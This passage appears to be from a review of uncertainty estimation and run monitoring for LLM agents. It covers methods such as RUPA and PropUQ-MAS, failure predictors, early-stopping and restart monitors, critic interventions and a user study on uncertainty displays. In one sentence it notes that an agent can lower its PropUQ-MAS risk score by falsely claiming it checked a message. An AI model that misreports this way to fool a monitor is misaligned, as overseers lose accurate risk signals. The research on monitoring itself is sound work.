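A run's steps do not always depend mainly on the ones just before them. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, therefore link each step to the earlier events it seems to depend on. Their method, RUPA, looks for links such as a repeated action, a reaction to an error message or a continuation of earlier reasoning. An agent's step gets its own uncertainty $U_t$ from entropy, while a tool result gets one from signs such as an error or an empty response. The uncertainty that step $t$ inherits is a weighted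 average over the linked events:

$$G_t=\frac{\sum_i w_{it}(P_i+Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}}$$

$P_i$ is the score of the earlier event, and $Q_{it}$ adds a penalty for drifting away from the goal. The weight $w_{it}$ depends on the type of link and shrinks by a fifth for each further step back. A repetition link has a strength of 0.95, and a link between events that are merely consecutive has a strength of 0.35.

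Suppose an agent repeats a failed search from two steps earlier. The failed search scored 0.8, and the step in between scored 0.2. Without the goal penalty and the adjustment for how informative each type of link is, their weights are 0.76 and 0.35 respectively. The inherited uncertainty is the weighted average, 0.61, compared with a plain average of 0.50. The step's final score is $U_t$ plus 70% of $G_t$ and 30% of a running average of earlier scores.

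In tests on three agent benchmarks, RUPA had the highest average AUROC for each of the six models, ahead of SAUP, UProp and three other methods. It beat the next-best method by 0.01 to 0.05. RUPA ranked first in 14 of the 18 model-benchmark pairs, but with GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench it scored 0.58 and UProp scored 0.72. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones lowered RUPA's average from 0.718 to 0.681, so the choice of links seems to matter.

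RUPA's formula adds each step's uncertainty to an average of earlier totals, so unless the software rescales the result, the score rises with every step. A run with a constant uncertainty of 0.1 would score 0.1 at the first step, 0.2 at the second and more after that. RUPA's score may therefore partly reflect the number of steps, and Ma and colleagues did not include the step number among the methods they compared.

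In a group of agents, the links are the messages they exchange. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate the risk $r_v$ that a message $v$ is wrong from the sender's own risk of error $u_v$ and the risks $r_p$ of the messages it relied on:

$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_p(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p)$$

where $\alpha_{pv}$ is the chance that the agent accepts message $p$ if it is wrong. Suppose a researcher's message has a risk of 0.30 and the writer who uses it has a risk of 0.10. If the writer accepts errors 90% of the time, the risk of the writer's text is 0.34. If the writer checks carefully and accepts only 20% of errors, the risk is 0.15, lower than the researcher's. In a chain of agents that accept everything, the formula becomes the product rule.

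The formula also assumes that errors from different sources are independent. If the writer relies on two researchers with a risk of 0.30 each, the formula gives a risk of 0.52. But if both researchers copied the same false web page, their errors always occur together, and the true risk is still about 0.34. In practice, $\alpha_{pv}$ is the agent's own report of how far it accepted the message, so an agent can lower the risk score by claiming to have checked something it didn't.

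Liu and colleagues tested groups of four agents, arranged in a chain, in a hierarchy or as equals, on mathematics, medicine and programming questions. Propagated uncertainty had a higher AUROC for the final answer than each agent's own uncertainty in 52 of 54 comparisons, often by only a few hundredths. The largest gain, from 0.60 to 0.79, was for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence when agents in a chain answered medical questions.

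### Judging the run as a whole

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested methods that don't use step scores. In self-assessment, the model reads the record up to its last action and judges whether it succeeded. The other methods run the agent three more times and measure how well the runs agree. One compares the sets of tools used. If the first run used a search tool and a booking tool, and another run used both plus a cancellation tool, the runs share two of three tools and their agreement is 0.67. Another method uses a separate model to judge whether two runs reached the same outcome.

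| Method | Extra work per task | Scores to choose from | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | At least 12 | 0.63 |
| Self-assessment | One model call | 2 | 0.69 |
| Agreement in actions | Three runs | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agreement in final messages | Three runs and a small entailment model | 1 | 0.60 |
| Agreement in outcomes | Three runs and three model calls | 1 | 0.69 |

The averages use the best score in each row for every model and dataset, chosen after the results were known. This favours token probabilities most, because they had the most scores to choose from. The last two rows did not benefit from this selection, so the comparison understates how well agreement in outcomes, at 0.69, performs relative to the rows that did.

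Self-assessment takes much less compute than repeated runs and did nearly as well on average, but its performance varied widely. When the model was asked whether it had succeeded, the probability it gave to "True" had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 on the function-calling tasks and 0.23 to 0.66 on the airline tasks.

The differences between methods are uncertain because the datasets are small. The 95% intervals were typically ±0.10, and ±0.17 with fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

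Agreement between runs can also mislead when an agent usually fails. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the telecom tasks, so most comparisons were between two failed runs, and agreement in outcomes had an AUROC of 0.34, which is worse than chance. Like rollouts, repeated runs are rarely practical outside a simulator.

### The same model in different software

A harness is the software that runs a model, executes its tool calls and manages its history. Changing the harness can change the model's success rate, so a score calibrated with one harness may be wrong with another. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same models with three harnesses and without tools. All three harnesses lowered Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on all five sets of questions, but one of them, ZeroClaw, raised Gemma-4-31B's on all five.

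Zhou and colleagues also recorded token entropy on three of the question sets. It often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the final answer was right. Some long runs with wrong final answers had low average entropy, both without tools and with the OpenCode harness. A harness that prompts more tool calls could therefore lower a run's average entropy without making its answer more reliable. They do not report an AUROC for each harness, so it is unclear how much the link between entropy and failure varies between them.

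Agreement between runs may be less sensitive to the software. When Bouchard and Chauhan switched GPT-4o-mini from writing its actions as text to the provider's built-in tool calling, the AUROC of two agreement scores barely changed. They tested this only on retail tasks.

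## Can the scores tell when to stop or correct a run?

A program that monitors an agent can stop a run that looks likely to fail, restart it, warn the agent or hand the task to someone else. But early predictions of which runs of the same task will fail are close to guessing. Published failure predictors have AUROCs of up to 0.94, but most of these figures come from comparing runs of different tasks, where a predictor can score well just by recognising hard tasks. Even a correct warning can make the outcome worse if the agent reacts badly to it.

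### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two SWE-Bench Verified tasks from the web framework Django. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other only once. Now take a predictor that never looks at a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failed and ten successful runs form 100 pairs:

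| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 81 | Right |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 | Wrong |
| Easy task | Easy task | 9 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 | Tie |

Ties count half, so the AUROC over all the runs is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50. The predictor identifies the harder task perfectly but cannot help decide which attempt at a task to stop.

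Within-task AUROC uses only the pairs in the last two rows. If task $u$ has $S_u$ successful and $F_u$ failed runs by the same model, and $A_u$ is the AUROC among them, then

$$A_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sum_u S_uF_uA_u}{\sum_u S_uF_u}$$

Tasks that the model always solves or never solves drop out. The usual AUROC, which pools all the runs, mixes the two kinds of comparison:

$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

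Here $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same task and model. It is 18% in the Django example but at most 0.07% in the large collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. At 0.07%, a predictor that went from guessing to perfect ranking within every task would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0003. Pooled AUROC therefore shows almost nothing about whether a predictor can distinguish a failing run.

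### What the first steps reveal

The study used four public collections in which models attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The predictors for the first three used visible features such as error messages, repeated actions and message lengths, while those for the fourth were linear probes on hidden states.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Early within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | Three Llama 3 models | 0.52–0.54 |
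| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 models | 0.50–0.54 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B | 0.51 |

In the SWE-agent collection, the within-task AUROC rose as the runs went on. In the last row of the next table, each run's score is its task's failure rate, as in the Django example.

| SWE-agent runs, predictor's information | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
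|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Task's failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.50 |

More than half of the runs had ended by turn 20, so the later figures cover only the longer runs. Among runs that all lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC still rose from 0.51 at turn 1 to 0.60 at turn 10, so the changing group does not explain that part of the rise. In the Latent Programming Horizons collection, predictors that used visible features were near chance early in the run and reached 0.66 only with complete runs. On the SWE-rebench collection, the within-task AUROC stayed at chance through turn 20.

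The difference between the SWE-agent and SWE-rebench results may come from the models. In LiveClawBench, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. If stronger agents fail less predictably, results from small or old models will overstate how useful monitors are for current models.

Probes that read hidden states after one to ten turns were barely better than chance at predicting which runs of the same task would succeed. Their average within-task AUROC was 0.513 on Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 on Qwen3.6-35B. The same states predicted the length of the run and the software repository almost perfectly, so they did contain information about the task. The Laguna test could have missed a weak signal because it had only 142 tasks with mixed outcomes, enough to rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more but not one of 0.53.

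Published tools gave similar results. EarlyEval, a released predictor of agent failure, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 on SWE-rebench before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.50 at that point and 0.49 to 0.52 after one step. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also rebuilt Automata and found that some of its early accuracy came from information a live monitor would not have. Its AUROC was 0.63 a quarter of the way through a run, a point that can be identified only after the run ends, and 0.57 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of text.

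Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in the same month in *Continue or Restart?*, using 147,002 coding-agent runs. The two studies share an author and the SWE-rebench runs, so they are not fully independent, but the second adds three other combinations of model and agent software. After 20,000 tokens, predictors based on counts of the agent's actions had within-task AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.50 in all four settings. By then, 88% of the agents in the SWE-rebench runs had already run a test and 33% had edited code.

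They also trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same task, so that it could not succeed by learning which tasks were hard. Its within-task AUROC was 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51. The action counts reached 0.56 on SWE-rebench after 60,000 tokens, when only 23% of the runs were still going.

### Would stopping have paid?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested whether stopping runs early is worthwhile by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Each policy's goal was to solve as many tasks as possible. When a policy chose a task, the replay drew one of that task's recorded runs and subtracted that run's tokens from the budget. If a monitor stopped the run after five turns, the replay subtracted only the tokens from those turns.

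Choosing the right tasks helped far more than stopping runs. With a budget of 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 53 tasks when the policy took them in turn. It solved 162 when the policy favoured tasks with a high expected success rate per token, starting from another model's results on the same tasks. A policy that knew every success rate in advance solved 173. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of task choice, because the policies had the other model's results and knew each task's average token use.

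On 250 separate tasks, Laguna-XS.2 solved 17 to 49 fewer with run stopping alone than with task choice alone. Adding the monitor to task choice made no clear difference.

For Laguna-XS.2, adding a simulated monitor to task choice helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens.

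A weak monitor stops good runs almost as often as bad ones. If the scores of successful and failed runs follow two normal curves of equal width, and the threshold stops 10% of the runs that would succeed, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.55 stops only 13% of the runs that would fail. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.90 stops 70%.

Restarting also leaves fewer tokens for the new attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed restarts after 20,000 tokens with a total limit of 75,000, which leaves 55,000, so a new attempt that needs 60,000 cannot succeed. Let $C$ be the chance that the current attempt succeeds within the limit and $G$ the chance that a new one succeeds with the remaining tokens. Restarting solves more tasks only if $G>C$. If the monitor cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones, $G$ is usually lower, because the current attempt is on average as promising as a new one and has more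 tokens in total.

The results for SWE-agent with Qwen3.5-122B show the effect:

| Policy after 20,000 tokens | Attempts solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Continue every run | 28.7% | 68,100 |
| Restart the lower-scoring half | 20.7% | 69,900 |
| Restart a random half | 18.7% | – |

The scores beat random choice by 2.0 percentage points, but little of this gain is evidence that they detect failing runs. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute about 1.75 points to restarting on different tasks, mainly by leaving easy ones alone, and only 0.24 points to picking the worse attempts at a task. They also compared continuing with a restart policy across all four settings, seven thresholds and four token limits. In 216 of 224 comparisons, continuing either solved more tasks without using more tokens or used fewer tokens without solving fewer tasks. Seven of the other eight were exact ties.

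### Systems that do report savings

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, tested early stopping with small models on a crafting game and a simulated web shop. After each of the first six rounds, a linear probe computes a failure score from the hidden state at the end of the agent's action, and the program stops the run if the score is above a threshold. They set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded pass all six checks. This saved between 25% and 60% of the generated tokens, depending on the model and environment.

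The thresholds have to be chosen together. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, between 96% and 98% pass both, depending on how much their rejections overlap. A formal guarantee also takes a lot of data. Even if the program stops none of $n$ successful test runs, the highest pass rate it can guarantee with 95% confidence is $0.05^{1/n}$, so guaranteeing 99% takes at least 299 successful runs.

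Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, but a probe can still recognise that an unseen task is hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest this may explain such early predictions. Stopping runs on hopeless tasks saves tokens, but a filter that reads the task description could save more by rejecting those tasks before the first step.

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, provide stronger evidence that a monitor can detect something about the run itself. Their monitor, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the problem and the agent's last eight steps. Besides final outcomes, it learned from two kinds of data that help separate progress from difficulty:

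- For each point in a run, they replayed the agent's commands and measured how many of the tests that the fix should repair already passed.
- They paired successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages, and trained the monitor to rank them correctly.

The monitor gives no alarms in the first 20 steps of a run, which can last up to 100 steps. With thresholds set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, it saved 14.6% to 20.4% of the tokens across four models. On Qwen3.6-27B, a rule that used only the number of steps saved 11.4%, more than half of the monitor's 20.4%. However, Qwen3.6-27B solves about two thirds of the tasks, so stopping 5% of its successful runs without retrying them would lower its success rate by about 3 percentage points.

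Wang and colleagues then tried restarting the stopped runs, using a looser threshold that stopped about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. Restarting from scratch barely changed Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, which went from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could inspect and reuse the old attempt's code edits, the rate rose to 71.8%. The new attempt did not see the old reasoning, and the edits took effect only if the agent chose to apply them. With a threshold that stopped about 10% of the runs that would have succeeded, this method raised three open models' success rates by 3 to 4 percentage points but used 21% to 37% more tokens.

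These results conflict less with the near-chance scores than they seem to, because the monitor waits until step 20, has learned from test results, and gives its restarts a fresh budget instead of a shared one. Both studies of restarts also found little or no benefit in starting from scratch. Measuring the monitor's within-task AUROC after step 20 would show how much of its saving comes from recognising failing runs. Establishing a net benefit would also require comparing the monitor with continuing every run and with choosing tasks in advance, all under the same token budget.

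### A good critic that lowered success

A program can also try to correct a run without ending it. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic to predict, after each step, whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.94. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning. The researchers tested both responses with and without calibrating the critic's scores. The table gives the range of success rates across these four versions. For GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, they used 30 tasks.

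| Tasks | Agent | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |

A simple formula explains why the critic helped only where the agent nearly always failed. Let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without the critic, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is

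$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p>d/(r+d)$. In a 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, and the intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate is then 82%, and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only 40% of the time, the same rates would have cost it 29 points. The 56% is a rough estimate, since the agent solved only about five of the 50 tasks without help.

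Even with the best of six thresholds, the critic's interventions left Qwen3-8B 3 points below its normal success rate on HotpotQA. At the standard threshold, the critic's interventions gave 51% success, and random interventions at the same rate gave 49%. All the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. After a single rollback, an agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search.

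Much of the critic's AUROC may reflect task difficulty, because it comes from 1,372 samples on only 21 tasks. But better prediction would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised success on HotpotQA by 4 to 8 points, compared with 7 to 11 points from running each task twice and always picking the better result. The draft-model gate described earlier had a similar problem on software tasks, where it prevented errors but the agent solved fewer tasks.

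### Intervention advantage

The formula for $\Delta$ describes an average over many runs, but a controller has to decide about one run at one moment. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, argue that it should estimate the intervention advantage, the expected gain from acting now over letting the agent continue. Lin and colleagues write it as

$$A_i(h_t)=\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{do}(i),h_t]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \text{continue},h_t]$$

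where $i$ is the intervention, $h_t$ the history up to step $t$ and $U$ the value of the outcome minus any costs.

Lin and colleagues contrast opening a wrong file with sending an email to the wrong person. Both runs can have the same risk of failure, but the agent can close the file and cannot recall the email. Suppose that each run has an 80% risk of failure if the agent continues. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and asking the user costs 0.05 and raises the chance of success to 90% if the mistake is still reversible. These are the advantages of asking:

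| Mistake | Asking before the action | Asking after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a wrong file | 0.90 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Sending a wrong email | 0.65 | −0.05 |

Asking after the email has been sent takes time and changes nothing. A controller given only the 80% risk would treat all four cases alike, even though it could wait for more evidence before interrupting the agent over the file but not over the email. A fixed risk threshold is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening always increases with risk.

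The source of the uncertainty also determines which intervention can help. Lin and colleagues note that a search cannot show what the user wants, and that asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much a controller loses by predicting only failure. In ALFWorld, they replayed runs by two small models up to a chosen point and then tried three options: continuing, handing the task to an expert program and quitting. The controller's regret is the difference in value between the best option and the one it chose. When the controller learned to predict failure, its average regret was 0.51. With the same input features and the same kind of model, a controller that learned the value of handing over had a regret of 0.09.

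Among the cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%. Calibration could not separate these cases, because it changes the scores' values but not their order. It cut the calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006 but left its regret at 0.318.

They then tested controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, where GPT-5.4 took over whenever a controller handed over.

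| Controller | Tasks handed over | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Trained on the outcomes of each option | 35% | 45% |
| Always hands over | 100% | 40% |

The trained controller did better with fewer handovers. But a failure counted as −1 in this test, and the controller's average value was only 0.03 higher than that of quitting every task immediately. The offline gain was also small on mathematics questions and within the noise on HotpotQA, where the intervention was only a second pass by the same model. Training the controller, like running rollouts, requires an environment that can return to an earlier state.

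### What people do with the scores

Handing a doubtful answer to a person helps only if the person checks it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested how the level at which a system shows uncertainty affects checking. The study recruited 275 people in the United States and analysed the results of the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. All 192 had at least an undergraduate degree, and none had a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding.

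Each person saw one of four versions, with 48 people per version:

- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
- **Output level:** one bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- **Relation level:** a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated uncertainty.
- **Token level:** the answer with each word shaded by its token probability, darker for less probable words.

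| Version | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Output level | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Relation level | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Token level | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the versions made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI about six percentage points more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Some participants said the shading showed them what to check, but the group as a whole did not click links or search significantly more than people who saw no uncertainty.

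Participants who saw the diagram, by contrast, were less confident in their own answers but also checked less. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question and web searches from 0.34 to 0.25. One participant explained that the tool seemed to summarise all the key information. People can therefore treat a detailed display of uncertainty as a substitute for the checking it is meant to encourage.

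These effects may not come from the level of detail alone, because each version also used a different display and the token version used a different kind of score. Villavicencio and colleagues chose this design because systems in practice differ in the same ways. The model was also often overconfident in its wrong answers, so the scores gave even careful readers limited help.
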